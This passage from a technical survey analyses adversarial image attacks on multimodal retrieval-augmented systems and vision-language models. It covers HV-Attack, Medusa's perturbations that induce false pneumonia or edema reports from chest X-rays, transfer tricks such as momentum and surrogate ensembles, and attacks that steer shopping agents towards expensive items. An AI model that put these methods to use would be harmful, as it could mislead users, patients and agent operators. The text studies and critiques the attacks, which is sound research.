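If the similarity score is a dot product, each passage's score is the sum of one part from the picture and one from the question, and the attacker can change only the picture's part. Suppose a useful passage gets 0.25 from the picture and 0.60 from the question, and an irrelevant one gets 0.15 and 0.40. The attacker has to overcome the useful passage's full lead of 0.30 by altering the picture. Lowering the useful passage's picture score to 0.05 and raising the irrelevant one's to 0.30 is enough, because the totals become 0.65 and 0.70.

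HV-Attack makes this change in two stages of PGD. It first looks for a reference image, the one whose embedding is least similar to that of the user's picture. A captioning model describes both. The first stage moves the altered picture away from the caption of the original and towards the caption of the reference, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(\lvert s_{\text{clean}}-\beta\,s_{\text{ref}}\rvert+\gamma,\;0\big),\qquad \beta=0.4,\quad \gamma=0.6.$$

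Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the query's similarity to the original caption and $s_{\text{ref}}$ is its similarity to the reference caption. The query embedding is the altered picture's embedding plus the embedding of that picture's own caption. If the similarities start at 0.8 and 0.3, the loss is 0.68 + 0.6 = 1.28. If they change to 0.4 and 0.5, the loss falls to 0.8.

The second stage starts from the first stage's perturbation and keeps the form of the loss, but adds the user's question. $s_{\text{clean}}$ now measures similarity to the question joined with the original caption, and $s_{\text{ref}}$ measures similarity to a text passage paired with the reference image. The first stage changes what the image seems to show, and the second steers the whole query towards a passage on the reference image's subject. Each stage takes 50 steps of 1/255 within a total budget of 8/255.

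The absolute value in the printed loss is odd and may be a misprint. If $s_{\text{clean}}$ fell to 0.1 while $s_{\text{ref}}$ rose to 0.6, the loss would be 0.74, above its minimum of 0.6, and the next steps would undo some of the progress. An ordinary hinge loss has no absolute value and would keep falling.

Luo and colleagues assume white-box access to the retriever. They use its text encoder to compute the embeddings to move toward or away from, and its image encoder to compute the gradient for the pixels. The loss also includes the altered image's caption, but a caption consists of discrete words, so the gradient presumably reaches the pixels only through the image encoder.

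The attack on the generator adds a ready-made noise pattern to the image and needs no access to the generator. The pattern comes from X-Transfer, an earlier method whose single pattern works on any image. The generator then receives the user's real question, an image that is harder for it to interpret, and five passages on a different subject, such as winter sports in the published example. *CC-VQA* (2026), which proposes a remedy for contradictory evidence in visual question answering, likewise names conflict between a model's own knowledge and the retrieved text as a cause of wrong answers.

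A practical weakness of this design is that the retriever and the generator receive different altered images, while a user uploads only one. Delivering both would require control of the service's internal connections, and an attacker with that much control could do damage in simpler ways. Adding the two patterns together could change a pixel by up to 16/255, and clipping the sum to 8/255 would probably weaken both.

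### What HV-Attack does to retrieval and answers

One set of tests used 5,046 OK-VQA questions about everyday photographs, with a knowledge base of 169,306 text passages. The other used InfoSeek questions, which ask for facts about what a picture shows, with a knowledge base of two million image-text pairs. Luo and colleagues say they sampled 1,000 InfoSeek questions, but the percentages they report correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 823.

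They count a search as successful if at least one of the top five passages contains a correct answer. The table shows the share of such searches and the generators' answer scores, before and after the attack, in per cent:

| Questions | Retriever | Answer in top five | Relative drop | BLIP-2 answers | LLaVA answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | CLIP, off the shelf | 50.57 → 14.00 | 72.32 | 38.53 → 28.39 | |
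| OK-VQA | CLIP, fine-tuned | 74.63 → 31.81 | 57.38 | 41.25 → 28.80 | |
| InfoSeek | SigLIP | 44.47 → 4.37 | 90.17 | 21.63 → 5.47 | 31.96 → 12.52 |
| InfoSeek | CLIP ViT-H | 43.26 → 2.31 | 94.66 | 20.41 → 3.28 | 29.77 → 10.45 |

For LLaVA on OK-VQA they report a single result, a fall from 63.30 to 54.19, without naming the retriever.

The paper's "success rates" of 72.32% and 57.38% are the relative drops in the table, not how often the attack produced a wrong answer. The fine-tuned retriever had the smaller relative drop but the larger absolute one, losing 43 percentage points while the off-the-shelf retriever lost 37. However, it started from a higher score, and under attack it still found an answer more than twice as often.

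The fine-tuned retriever is the more relevant case for an operator who has adapted the search to the task. Luo and colleagues compared several attacks on both versions:

| Attack | CLIP, off the shelf | CLIP, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.57% | 74.63% |
| LMM Attack | 12.76% | 56.92% |
| First stage only | 21.94% | 54.48% |
| Second stage only | 19.70% | 37.65% |
| Both stages | 14.00% | 31.81% |

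LMM Attack, an older method that had to be reimplemented for the comparison, alters an image to make it less similar to its own caption. It did slightly better than HV-Attack on the off-the-shelf retriever and much worse on the fine-tuned one. Random noise barely affected the fine-tuned retriever even at 64/255, eight times HV-Attack's perturbation budget.

Luo and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches the retriever how questions relate to answers, so perturbing the image alone has less effect. Consistent with this, the second stage, which uses the question and a passage, accounts for most of the attack's effect on the fine-tuned retriever. The combined attack takes twice as many steps as either stage alone, which may explain part of its advantage, although they report that results had levelled off by 50 steps per stage.

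The first stage doesn't use the user's question, so someone could run it without knowing the question, simply by publishing an altered photograph. As its row in the table shows, this would cut the fine-tuned retriever's success from 75% to 54%. An attacker who knew the question could cut it by another 23 percentage points.

### How Medusa aims for a false diagnosis

HV-Attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. Shang and colleagues aimed for a specific false diagnosis, either pneumonia or edema (here, fluid in the lungs) in a healthy person. The system they targeted compares a chest X-ray with written reports and retrieves five of them. A vision-language model then writes a new report from the X-ray, the retrieved reports and a fixed instruction.

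The two tasks, writing pneumonia reports and diagnosing edema, each have a separate knowledge base of 1,000 reports of the disease and 1,000 normal reports. The attack used 100 X-rays that the system consistently judged to be normal.

The attacker picks $K$ reports that describe the disease. Let $s_k$ be the cosine similarity between the altered X-ray and the $k$-th of these, and $s_0$ its similarity to the patient's true report. The loss is

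$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s_k/\tau}+e^{s_0/\tau}},\qquad \tau=0.07.$$

The fraction is the false reports' share of the total weight, where a report's weight grows exponentially with its similarity. With this $\tau$, raising the similarity by 0.05 doubles the weight. Suppose two false reports have similarities of 0.20 and 0.25 and the true one has 0.35. Their weights are about 17, 36 and 148, so the false share is 26% and the loss is 1.34. After the attack, the false reports might have similarities of 0.35 and 0.30 and the true one 0.25. The false share then rises to 86% and the loss falls to 0.15.

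This loss can fall when the X-ray moves close to a single false report, because the nearest false report has the largest weight. An adversarial hub instead targets an average of many embeddings. The loss's gradient also shrinks once the false reports are much closer to the X-ray than the normal report is, a property that the retrieval loss of Shereen and colleagues lacks. However, the loss compares the false reports with only one normal report, while the system searches a thousand normal reports.

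### The surrogates and the two loops

The attacker doesn't have the hospital's retriever, so the perturbation is computed on surrogate models. Shang and colleagues name three models trained on medical images and text (MGVLA, MedCLIP and LoVT) and add a general-purpose CLIP model. They average the loss over these models, hoping that a change that misleads all of them will also mislead the hospital's retriever.

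A second term, borrowed from a training method called invariant risk minimisation, penalises disagreement between the models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IRM}}=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\lVert g_j-\bar g\rVert^2.$$

Here $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding in model $j$, and $\bar g$ is the average of these gradients over the $J$ models. If two models have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5) and the penalty is 0.5. If the gradients agree, the penalty is zero. The attack adds this penalty with a weight of 0.1.

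It is unclear what this comparison measures, because the first number in one model's embedding has no particular relation to the first number in another's. Two models can encode the same information about the picture and still have different gradients. Gradients with respect to the pixels would be directly comparable, as they were in the joint attack on page images.

The optimisation splits the surrogates into two groups and runs two loops:

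1. The inner loop lowers the average loss and the penalty on the first group. Each step moves the pixels by 1/255 according to the sign of all the gradients accumulated so far, which smooths out changes of direction.
2. The outer loop takes further steps on the second group to keep the perturbation from fitting the first group too closely.

Shang and colleagues call the second group held-out models, but these models also supply gradients, so the final picture is optimised on both groups.

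The paper gives 5 iterations for the inner loop and 100 for the outer one. The printed algorithm runs the loops one after the other, so the agreement penalty would affect only the first five steps, and the next hundred could undo them. The actual attack may instead have nested the loops, with five inner steps in each of 100 rounds, which would make it quite different from the printed version.

### What counts as success, and which parts of Medusa help

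DeepSeek, a language model, judges whether each generated report contains a definite sign of the disease. The success rate is the share of the 100 X-rays for which DeepSeek finds such a sign in the report. Three annotators with medical expertise checked 500 reports, and DeepSeek matched their majority judgment on 96.6% of them.

This measure is end-to-end, so the false diagnosis has to appear in the final text, but the report doesn't have to convince a doctor. One published example describes pneumonia in both lungs and then calls the lungs clear.

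Shang and colleagues report no results on the surrogate models used to compute the perturbations. On retrievers they present as unseen, success ranged from 11% to 99%, depending on the retriever, the generator, the task and the budget. Without the surrogate results, readers can't tell whether a failure came from poor transfer or from a perturbation that didn't work well even on the surrogates. The paper also describes the surrogates inconsistently, in one passage as separate from the three tested retrievers and in another as those same retrievers, taking turns as surrogates for each other.

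For the pneumonia task at 8/255, the paper shows what happens without two of the components. Averaged over three retrievers and two generators, the success rates are:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Complete attack | 72.7% |
| Without the agreement penalty | 65.0% |
| Without the general-purpose CLIP model | 68.3% |
| Without either | 60.0% |

The penalty helped in all six combinations, by 5 to 11 points, although its meaning is unclear. Most of the success remains when both components are removed. This remaining success must come from the contrastive loss, the medical surrogates or the loops, but no test isolates any of these.

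The attack may also be easier because the knowledge base contains only two kinds of report, so an X-ray whose embedding moves away from the normal reports moves towards the disease reports. In a hospital archive with hundreds of diagnoses, the same shift could move it towards reports of almost any diagnosis.

### Disruption, a chosen finding and the budget

The two attacks differ in almost every respect that affects their success rates:

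| | HV-Attack | Medusa |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong answer | A chosen false finding |
| Access | Weights of the target retriever, none to the generator | Weights of surrogates only |
| Pictures needed | One for the retriever, one for the generator | One |
| Budget | 8/255 for each picture | 2/255 to 32/255 |
| Success rate | Relative fall in retrieval or answer scores | Share of reports with the false finding |

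At Medusa's largest budget, each pixel can change by an eighth of the full range. That is a lot for a smooth grey X-ray.

Even a perturbation of 8/255 isn't necessarily invisible, although Luo and colleagues call it imperceptible. In a user study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people looking for altered pictures flagged 27.4% of those made with M-Attack-V2 at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. In a second test at 16/255, participants picked out about 30% of the M-Attack-V2 pictures but 84% of those made with another attack, AnyAttack. The perturbation's pattern evidently matters as much as its budget, so results for one attack can't show how visible HV-Attack or Medusa would be.

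Changing the search results is also much easier than controlling what they change to. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Clouds to Hallucinations*, measured the two separately on aerial and satellite images. Their attack, CloudWeb, adds clouds and haze so that the search returns descriptions of bad weather. It adjusts properties such as the clouds' opacity by repeated trial and selection, and the researchers concede that the result can look artificial. With the retriever GeoRSCLIP, plain blurring changed the top five results for 99.7% of images but put a weather description among them for only 0.9%. CloudWeb changed the top five just as often and included a weather description for 43.3%.

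### How much of the effect survives retrieval

Luo and colleagues argue that a perturbation weakens on its way through the system because it affects the answer partly through the choice of passages. Their ablation covers only retrieval, but we can estimate the loss from their comparison of HV-Attack with the X-Transfer noise alone, applied to the image that both the retriever and the generator receive. HV-Attack apparently gives the generator the same noise, so the two tests should differ only in what the retriever finds.

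With fine-tuned CLIP and BLIP-2 on OK-VQA, the results were:

| Condition | Answer in top five | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.63% | 41.25% |
| X-Transfer noise for both models | 72.69% | 35.54% |
| HV-Attack | 31.81% | 28.80% |

The noise hardly affected retrieval but lowered answer scores by 5.7 points. HV-Attack lowered retrieval scores by 41 points more than the noise did, but answer scores by only 6.7 points more. Slightly less than half of HV-Attack's damage to the answers therefore came from the altered image's effect on the generator, and the rest came from retrieving the wrong passages.

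Why the second cost is so small follows from a simple model. Let $r$ be the share of searches that find an answer, $a_1$ the average score on those questions and $a_0$ the average score on the others:

$$A=r\,a_1+(1-r)\,a_0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta A=(a_1-a_0)\,\Delta r.$$

When retrieval gets worse, the answer score falls in proportion to $a_1-a_0$, the benefit of having a useful passage. Here that benefit is 6.74/0.4088, or about 16 points. If the attack reduced $r$ to zero, the score would still be about 24%, because BLIP-2 can answer many of these questions without a useful passage. The estimate is rough because it assumes that all useful passages help equally and that all irrelevant ones do equal harm.

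On InfoSeek, the same calculation with SigLIP gives a benefit of 32 points for BLIP-2 and 37 for LLaVA, so more of the retrieval damage affects the answers. With CLIP ViT-H, the benefit is only 16 points for BLIP-2 and 13 for LLaVA, but these two estimates are based on differences of 15 and 12 answers.

The InfoSeek results also suggest that an attacker sometimes does not need a second image. LMM Attack, which gives both models the same image, reduced LLaVA's accuracy to 11.79% under SigLIP and 9.48% under CLIP ViT-H, slightly lower than HV-Attack did. Against BLIP-2, however, HV-Attack was far stronger, reducing accuracy to 5.47% under SigLIP and 3.28% under CLIP ViT-H, compared with 11.91% and 13.00% for LMM Attack.

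Medusa's results can't be separated this way. Shang and colleagues write that the generator receives the retrieved reports with "the original image", which could mean either the altered X-ray as submitted or the unaltered one. If it was unaltered, the whole effect would have come through retrieval. The choice of generator made some difference even with the same altered images and retrievers. In the complete attack at 8/255, LLaVA-Med wrote the false pneumonia finding for 75.7% of X-rays on average, and the general-purpose LLaVA did so for 69.7%.

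CloudWeb allows a more direct measurement for a chosen change. Han and colleagues took the 303 of 700 pictures (43.3%) that retrieved a weather description and gave these cases to several generators. LLaVA-1.5 produced a new weather-related answer for 86 of them (28%) and Qwen2.5-VL for 172 (57%), which is 12% and 25% of all 700 pictures. Some of these answers may come from the visible clouds rather than the retrieved text. On the same 303 cases, randomly generated clouds led LLaVA-1.5 to only 12 new weather answers, which suggests that the retrieved text matters, but those clouds may also have been fainter. Giving the generator the clear picture with the weather descriptions would separate the two effects.

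## Why a perturbation made on one model can work on another

An attacker who doesn't have access to a system's weights computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, or on several as in Medusa, and relies on it transferring to the target. This works when small changes to the same pixels affect the surrogate and the target in similar ways. Comparing their gradients measures that similarity.

### When two gradients point the same way

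Let $g_S$ and $g_T$ be the gradients of the surrogate's loss and the target's loss with respect to the pixels. The formulas below are for an attacker who raises a loss. For one who lowers a loss, the signs are reversed. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the target's loss by roughly its inner product with the target's gradient:

$$\mathcal{L}_T(x+\delta)\approx\mathcal{L}_T(x)+\delta\cdot g_T.$$

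The attacker doesn't know $g_T$ and moves along $g_S$ instead. For a perturbation of length $\eta$,

$$\delta=\eta\,\frac{g_S}{\lVert g_S\rVert}\qquad\text{gives}\qquad\delta\cdot g_T=\eta\,\lVert g_T\rVert\cos(g_S,g_T).$$

With white-box access, a perturbation of the same length would raise the loss by $\eta\lVert g_T\rVert$. The cosine is therefore the fraction of this increase that the transferred perturbation achieves.

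Take an image with two pixel values and a surrogate gradient of (5, 12), which has length 13. A perturbation of length 0.13 in this direction is (0.05, 0.12). Its effect on two possible targets is:

| Target | Gradient | Rise in loss | Rise with white-box access | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 6) | 0.40 + 0.72 = 1.12 | 1.30 | 86% |
| B | (12, −4) | 0.60 − 0.48 = 0.12 | 1.64 | 7% |

Target B is the more sensitive of the two because its gradient is longer, but that gradient is nearly orthogonal to the surrogate's, so the perturbation hardly affects Target B.

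A perturbation can work on another model even if it keeps only a small share of its white-box effect. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, a step of 8/255 on a 448 × 448 image that keeps only 5% of that effect still shifts the weighted sum by about 940 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same strength typically shifts it by about 24 times the average weight size.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) names three quantities that govern transfer. The size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's gradient both appear in the formula above. The third is the variance of the surrogate's loss. A complicated model's loss has many small bumps that depend on the particular training data. An attack can get stuck on one of these bumps, and the image may then fail even on the same type of model trained on other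 data. Simpler models have smoother losses and typically made better surrogates in the paper's experiments.

Demontis and colleagues also prefer attacks that use the whole perturbation budget. An attack that stops at the surrogate's first mistake leaves the image just past the surrogate's decision boundary, and a target with a slightly different boundary may still classify it correctly. They tested the theory on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware. Their classifiers ranged from logistic regression to convolutional networks, all much simpler than a vision-language model.

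### How an attack overfits its surrogate

For larger image classifiers, the best evidence comes from a benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They sorted more than a hundred transfer attacks into six families and ran the attacks of each family under the same conditions. The perturbations in the next table come from ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with 1,000 photographs and a budget of 16/255. VGG-16 is also convolutional, while ViT is a transformer. The numbers are the shares of pictures that each model labelled wrongly:

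| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum and variance tuning | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% |

Increasing the attack from one step to ten doubled its success on the surrogate, ResNet-50, but lowered it on both of the other models. The extra steps evidently fitted the perturbation to details of ResNet-50 that the other two don't share.

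Variance tuning replaces the gradient at the current image with roughly the average gradient over nearby images, which smooths small bumps in the surrogate's loss. Success on ViT more than doubled compared with momentum alone. This is consistent with the theory's prediction about the third quantity, although the benchmark wasn't designed to test it.

The benchmark also casts doubt on some published improvements. The attack with momentum succeeded for an average of 38.3% of pictures across all thirteen models and defences, while three methods from later papers averaged only 31% to 36%.

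### Momentum, resizing and several surrogates

Momentum addresses the instability of single steps. The attack adds up the gradients from all its steps so far and moves according to the sign of the total:

$$m_{t+1}=\mu\,m_t+\frac{\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x_t)}{\lVert\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x_t)\rVert_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1})\big).$$

The division puts all gradients on the same scale, and $\mu$ sets how much of the old total remains. Suppose one pixel's scaled gradients over four steps are 0.5, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.1. Without momentum, the pixel goes up, down, up and down. With $\mu=1$, the totals are 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, so the pixel goes up at every step.

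Momentum also helps attacks transfer to commercial models. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that a model would describe them like a different, chosen photograph. They computed the changes on CLIP models with a budget of 16/255. Adding momentum raised the attack's average success rate across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash from 38% to 60%.

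Random resizing and cropping address a different kind of overfitting. A transformer cuts the picture into a fixed grid of patches, and a perturbation can depend on where the patch edges lie. Another model resizes the picture differently, which moves those edges. If the attacker randomly resizes or crops the picture before computing each gradient, the perturbation accumulates only changes that work at many sizes and positions.

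*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) used resizing in attacks on shopping agents, models that choose what to buy from a screenshot of a shop. In its comparison of older methods, adding random resizing to a momentum-based attack raised success on GPT-4o from 18% to 22%, a difference of only eight scenarios out of 200.

An ensemble of surrogates deals with the peculiarities of any one model. As an idealisation, suppose every model's gradient is the sum of a shared part $c$ and a private part of length $\sigma$, and that all these parts are orthogonal to each other. Averaging the gradients of $J$ surrogates keeps $c$ but shrinks the private part to $\sigma/\sqrt J$. The cosine with an unseen target's gradient is then

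$$\frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\lVert c\rVert^2+\sigma^2/J}\;\sqrt{\lVert c\rVert^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

If the private part is three times as long as the shared one, the cosine with the target is 0.10 with one surrogate, 0.16 with three and 0.22 with nine. Adding more surrogates cannot raise it above 0.32, because the target has a private part too.

Success rates can rise much faster than the cosine, because an answer changes only once the perturbation is strong enough. Yuan and colleagues ran three attacks with one CLIP surrogate and with three. The success rates changed as follows:

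| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 2% → 23.4% | 1% → 49.2% | 2% → 26.8% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 7% → 37.9% | 13% → 64.5% | 7% → 47.5% |
| FRA-Attack (their own) | 6% → 44.5% | 23% → 76.8% | 14% → 50.8% |

M-Attack matches random crops of the altered picture to a target picture. It almost never worked with a single surrogate model, so cropping can't make up for a lack of surrogates. It did better with three surrogates, but one of them is a CLIP model much larger than the single surrogate, so part of the gain may come from that model's size.

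Averaging over surrogate models cancels the effects that don't carry over to the target only if those effects differ between surrogates. Three CLIP models may share quirks that the target lacks, and averaging does not remove them.

### Images, captions and the third stage

Some attacks on models like CLIP alter a picture and its caption together, so that a search no longer matches them. An attacker who pushes the picture away from only one caption may exploit how the surrogate encodes that caption. The 2023 Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) addresses this by requiring the perturbation to work across several captions for each picture and several versions of the picture, made by rescaling it and adding noise.

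SGA first alters the caption, then the picture, and finally returns to the original caption and alters it to fit the new picture. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argue that this last stage overfits the surrogate, because it increases a distance that is already large there without necessarily increasing it in other models. Their method omits this stage. On one set of photographs and captions, it beat the strongest earlier method by 8 to 15 percentage points on unseen models and took about 36% of the time. The gains also come from better word selection and a different optimiser, so they don't isolate the effect of omitting the last stage.

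An attacker who plants a picture in a knowledge base can't change the user's question, so the caption stages are of no use. The attacker can still optimise the picture against a set of texts, such as several wordings of the same question.

### Removing the surrogate's own part of the gradient

Averaging reduces the private part of the gradient indirectly. Two methods from 2026 try to identify it and take it out.

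In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on random noise and on the blurry average of a whole dataset, then added them to real photographs. These perturbations worked against the CLIP surrogate and transferred fairly well to a related CLIP model, but much less well to ALBEF and TCL, which combine images and text differently. Consistent with this, the surrogate's gradients were better aligned with those of ALBEF and TCL when computed on real photographs than when computed on noise or the average image.

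Their method, DeBias-Attack, therefore treats a perturbation computed on the near-empty average image as an estimate of the surrogate's quirks. At each step, it computes a main gradient $g_m$ and a reference gradient $g_r$, and subtracts the part of $g_m$ that points along $g_r$:

$$\tilde g=g_m-\frac{\max(0,\;g_m\cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r.$$

For $g_m=(5,3)$ and $g_r=(1,1)$, the inner product is 8 and the squared length of $g_r$ is 2. The method subtracts (4, 4), which leaves (1, −1), so the second pixel now moves in the opposite direction.

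The subtraction removes the right part only if directions that ignore the picture's content are also specific to the surrogate, which isn't always true. X-Transfer, the ready-made pattern in HV-Attack, works on any picture and still transfers. It reached 36% on GPT-4o in Qian and Kang's comparison. If the target is another CLIP model, the subtraction may even remove something useful.

Yuan and colleagues use a fixed rule instead of an estimate. Following earlier work, they assume that the surrogate-specific part of the gradient lies mostly in its high frequencies (rapid changes from one pixel to the next). The attack splits the gradient into frequency components with a discrete cosine transform, multiplies each component by $(1-d)^{1.5}$, where $d$ runs from 0 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest, and transforms the result back. This keeps 85% of a component at $d=0.1$, 35% at 0.5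 and 3% at 0.9.

Removing the filter lowered the success rate from 44.5% to 39.0% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 72.7% on Claude Opus 4.6, but raised it from 50.8% to 53.1% on Gemini 3 Flash. These effects are much smaller than those of momentum and additional surrogates.

### Attacking the image encoder or the whole model

A vision-language model consists of an image encoder, a language model, and a connector that converts the encoder's output into the language model's input. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, distinguish two kinds of attack. An *encoder-based attack* changes the visual features that the encoder produces, while an *end-to-end attack* uses the whole model to change its written answer. In both, the gradient reaches the pixels through the encoder, as it does in attacks on a retriever. In an encoder-based attack, the gradient of the loss with respect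 to the features depends only on the features, for example on how far they have moved from the original ones. In an end-to-end attack, it also depends on a particular connector and language model, so the perturbation can overfit to those as well as to the encoder.

An encoder-based attack transfers only if the perturbation changes the features the target's encoder produces and that change alters what the target's language model writes. Many earlier studies assumed that the target and the surrogate use the same encoder, in which case the first condition holds automatically.

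Zhang and colleagues tested less similar pairs of models. Their attack, GDA, allows larger changes in regions that match a short caption of the picture. They computed it on one CLIP model with an average perturbation budget of 8/255 and used a model to judge whether the target's new caption was wrong. The attack succeeded for 55.4% of photographs on LLaVA, which uses a CLIP encoder, 39.0% on Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2% on InternVL3.

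Part of each success rate is probably not due to the attack. One of the weaker attacks left LLaVA's captions as similar to the photographs as before, yet the judge still counted 17.6% of them as successes. GDA's lead over older attacks may also come partly from its budget rule, which limits only the average pixel change. If the caption matched only a quarter of the picture, and matched it evenly, pixels in that quarter could change by 27/255.

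They attribute poor transfer to models attending to different regions. Their measurements support the difference in attention, but don't clearly support it as the cause of poor transfer. The overlap between the most important fifth of the patches for LLaVA and for the CLIP model was 0.112 (patches in both groups divided by patches in either), about the same as the 0.111 expected from two random selections. Yet LLaVA was the easiest of the three targets to attack, so a similar encoder seems to matter more than similar attention.

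With three CLIP surrogates and random resizing, GDA also altered the captions of commercial models, with success rates of 80.0% on GPT-4o, 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% on GPT-5.4. Yuan and colleagues had a lower success rate on GPT-5.4, 44.5%, despite allowing twice the average budget, because their attack must produce the description of a chosen picture, not just any wrong description. Their results barely changed when the models reasoned at length before answering (46.1% on the reasoning version of GPT-5.4), which suggests that later reasoning can't recover information the encoder has already lost.

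End-to-end attacks transfer less reliably. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues reported that images optimised through whole vision-language models to make them comply with harmful requests rarely worked on other models, unless those models were nearly identical to the originals. The later successes on commercial models are consistent with this finding, since most come from encoder-based attacks, which change what the model appears to see rather than dictating its words.

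Qian and Kang's attack is a partial exception. One of its two losses is computed through whole models and raises the probability of the target click coordinates. The other is computed on the encoder and moves the expensive product's features towards those of cheap goods. The combined attack transferred, but it is unclear which loss accounts for this, because Qian and Kang tested the losses separately only on the model used to compute the attack. On that model, each loss alone reached 39% to 45%, and the two together reached 82%.

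In multimodal RAG, the retrieval loss depends only on an encoder. The joint attack's generation loss depends on the whole generator and targets an exact sentence, and losses of this kind have transferred poorly between models.

### How transfer falls with distance between models

Each of Qian and Kang's 200 scenarios shows an expensive item and a cheap one, and the user asks for the cheap one. The attacker changes only the expensive item's photograph, by at most 8/255, but also has to know the layout of the screen. The share of scenarios in which GPT-4o chose the expensive item depended on the surrogates:

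| Surrogates | Expensive item chosen |
|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 13% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 16% |
| Both | 41% |
| Both and MiniGPT-4 | 43% |
| Both, with InternVL added | 45% |

Most of the gain came from adding the second surrogate. The gains levelled off faster than the idealised formula predicts, perhaps because the models added later have much in common with the first two. With Qwen-VL alone, the perturbation did worse than a visible "Best Deal" label, which worked in 19% of scenarios. On the 2024 versions of Gemini and Claude, the success rate was 9% to 11% with one surrogate and 35% to 39% with the pair.

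Qian and Kang also ran a small test with different image encoders. The attack success rate was 82% with the original CLIP encoder, 52% with EVA-CLIP (a larger, related model), 45% with SigLIP and 39% with InternViT. They call all these figures descriptive and this test preliminary, so the order of the encoders is more informative than the exact values.

Distance matters even more in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (Han, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a study of document pages. The attack prints the word "confidential" repeatedly across a page as a pale watermark and alters only the pixels inside its strokes, about 8% of the page. It makes the page's visual features as different as possible from those of the clean page, without using any questions or answers. When the perturbation was computed on the same model it was tested on, it spoiled 96.8% of Qwen2.5-VL's correct answers and 71.9% of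 InternVL2.5's.

For transfer, they reused the altered pages on other models, with 894 questions about 200 pages. An ordinary watermark also causes some errors, so the difference from it is the fairer measure:

| Computed on | Tested on | Ordinary watermark | Adversarial watermark | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-8B | InternVL-2B | 12.1% | 50.1% | 38.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 with Mistral | LLaVA-1.6 with Vicuna | 24.2% | 66.3% | 42.1 |
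| Qwen-7B | Qwen-3B | 6.1% | 17.1% | 11.0 |
| Qwen-7B | InternVL-8B | 9.5% | 12.3% | 2.8 |
| InternVL-8B | Qwen-7B | 5.2% | 11.4% | 6.2 |

The attack transferred well between the two LLaVA models, which have the same type of encoder but different language models. Between different architectures, it added only 3 to 6 points, even though it could change pixels in the strokes by half of their full range, sixteen times a limit of 8/255. The results for the two Qwen models show that an attack doesn't necessarily transfer well between models in the same family.

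Each of these watermarks was made using a single surrogate. An attacker who used several would probably do better, as with the photographs, but these results don't show by how much.

### Photographs and text-rich pages

Most of the techniques above come from work on photographs, and some may work poorly on document pages. Yuan and colleagues shrink every picture to 224 × 224 pixels. At that size, ordinary print on a page is illegible, so the surrogate's gradients can carry little information about individual words.

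Models that read documents work at much higher resolution and divide the page in different ways. InternVL2.5 cuts the page into up to twelve tiles of 448 × 448 pixels and adds a thumbnail, while Qwen2.5-VL accepts a page of up to 12.8 million pixels as one image. A perturbation made for one model's way of dividing the page may therefore not work on the other model.

The watermark attack on Qwen2.5-VL depended heavily on the exact size of the page. When Han and colleagues shrank the pages so that the longer side was at most 1,280 pixels, the success rate fell from 97.6% to 16.6%, not far above the 9.1% for an ordinary watermark. Computing the watermark for several sizes at once, the counterpart of random resizing, raised the success rate on the shrunken pages to 32.9% but lowered it at the original size to 86.0%. The success rate of the InternVL2.5 attack fell less, from 72.0% to 48.9%.

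Random crops may also help less with pages of text, because a crop from a contract shows different words from the rest of the page, while a crop from a photograph of a dog usually still shows part of the dog. GDA has a similar problem, because a short caption such as "a page of text" doesn't identify the sentence that answers the user's question.

The low-pass filter could even weaken the attack on pages. Letters consist of sharp, high-frequency edges, and the filter suppresses the part of the gradient that would change them. The smooth changes that remain mainly affect the background. An attacker could test this by running the attack with and without the filter on the same pages, using the same surrogates.

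## Measured transfer in retrieval-augmented systems

The transfer results so far concern a single model that receives an altered image. In multimodal RAG, an attacker without access to the models has to fool both the retriever and the generator with the same image.

Suppose an image succeeds at each stage for 90% of questions on the models used to compute it. On an unseen retriever, retrieval success falls to 30%, and on an unseen generator, generation success falls to 40%. If the two rates are independent, end-to-end success is their product:

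| Test | Retrieval success | Generation success | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models known | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| New retriever only | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| New generator only | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Both new | 30% | 40% | 12% |

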